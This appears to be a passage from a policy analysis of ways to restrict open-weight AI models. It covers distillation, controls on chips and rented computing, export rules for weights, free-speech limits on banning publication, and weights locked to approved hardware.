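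Controls on hosted models can also lengthen the lag. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting abilities from its models by asking them huge numbers of questions, a practice called distillation. If distillation accounts for much of the progress of open-weight models, keeping those laboratories away from the newest hosted models would slow them down, but nobody has published a good measure of its contribution. Such a control would have to catch accounts that make very large numbers of requests, which is easier than checking every user's nationality.

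### Controls that remain after publication

Khawam thinks export controls can still use some chokepoints after a model is published, and advanced chips are the most obvious. Serving a model as large as K3 to many users takes many of these chips, so limiting them can restrict the scale of misuse even when everyone has the model file.

Rented computing is a second candidate, because a foreign user can use American chips without importing any. The law is also weakest here, since the doubts about whether using Fable was an export apply to renting a chip over the internet too. The Remote Access Security Act would help to close that gap. Cloud companies could then have to check who was renting large clusters, but they would find it much harder to notice someone who rented eight chips for an afternoon or used a provider in a country with no such rule.

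Limits on chips, like high running costs, do more to reduce harms that require thousands of copies of a model than harms that require one correct answer. The limits will also become less effective as smaller models catch up with K3.

A government can restrict weights more effectively before publication, while they are still in one place. Rozenshtein thinks weights are the part of an AI model that fits export law most naturally, since they are the technology itself and not a service. The Biden administration put some weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. According to Reddie, the rule exempted open-weight models from its licensing requirements because nobody could practically contain them once they were public. The exemption makes sense for weights already in circulation, but applying it to weights that a developer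 is about to publish would leave out the releases that are hardest to undo.

### Whether the US government can forbid publication

An American developer could argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents the government from requiring permission to publish model weights. Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption software raised the same question in the 1990s but left no binding answer.

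Even a lasting victory for Bernstein might not have settled whether AI model weights are protected speech. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, much as they might read a paper. Nobody can read trillions of weights that way, and most people who download them want to run the model. This makes weights look more like a machine than a text. But researchers also study weights directly to understand how models work, and publishing them lets other scientists check a developer's results. Even if a court decided that weights are speech, it could still allow a narrow restriction on a model that the government had shown to be exceptionally dangerous.

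The Commerce Department's export rules exempt widely available software, and a separate law on economic sanctions bars controls on "informational materials". Harvard Law Review traces both to the same concern for free access to information. Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers were informational materials, but dropped the case before a judge could consider the point.

A general licence requirement for all open-weight models would probably be harder to defend in court than a rule limited to models that had failed a specific safety test. Either rule would bind American developers much more than foreign ones. No ruling on the American constitution would have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3 from China. If the United States restricted only its own developers, the main effect might be to leave Chinese companies as the suppliers of open-weight models, unless China agreed to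 similar limits.

### Locking weights to approved hardware

A proposal from 2026 would let developers distribute weights that run only on approved hardware. One way to do this is to encrypt the weights and keep the key inside a protected part of the chip. The chip decrypts the weights as needed, without exposing them to its owner in readable form. If each chip also had to renew its permission every month, the developer could withdraw a model from customers' own computers by refusing the renewal.

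That would make a durable good more like a consumable one. Customers could keep private data on their own premises, a common reason for choosing open weights, while the developer kept some power to stop misuse. A government could require the lock for only the most capable models.

A demonstration can show that a locked model works on an approved chip and fails on an unapproved one. It is much weaker evidence that the lock would survive an attack, because a chip's owner can spend months measuring its power use, probing its circuits or looking for mistakes in its software. A short trial also cannot show whether manufacturers around the world would build the lock into their products, or who would decide which chips to approve. Security would depend on the weakest approved chip, since an attacker who extracted readable weights from it could publish an unlocked copy.

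The lock could not restrict K3 or any other model whose readable weights are already public. It would help only with future models, and only if their developers chose it or governments required it. Many open-weight developers would refuse, because the lock can stop independent research as well as misuse, and because their users want a model that nobody can take away. The idea is more promising for companies that now offer only hosted access and want to let selected customers run a model themselves. This would still be riskier than keeping the weights private, because the lock might fail.
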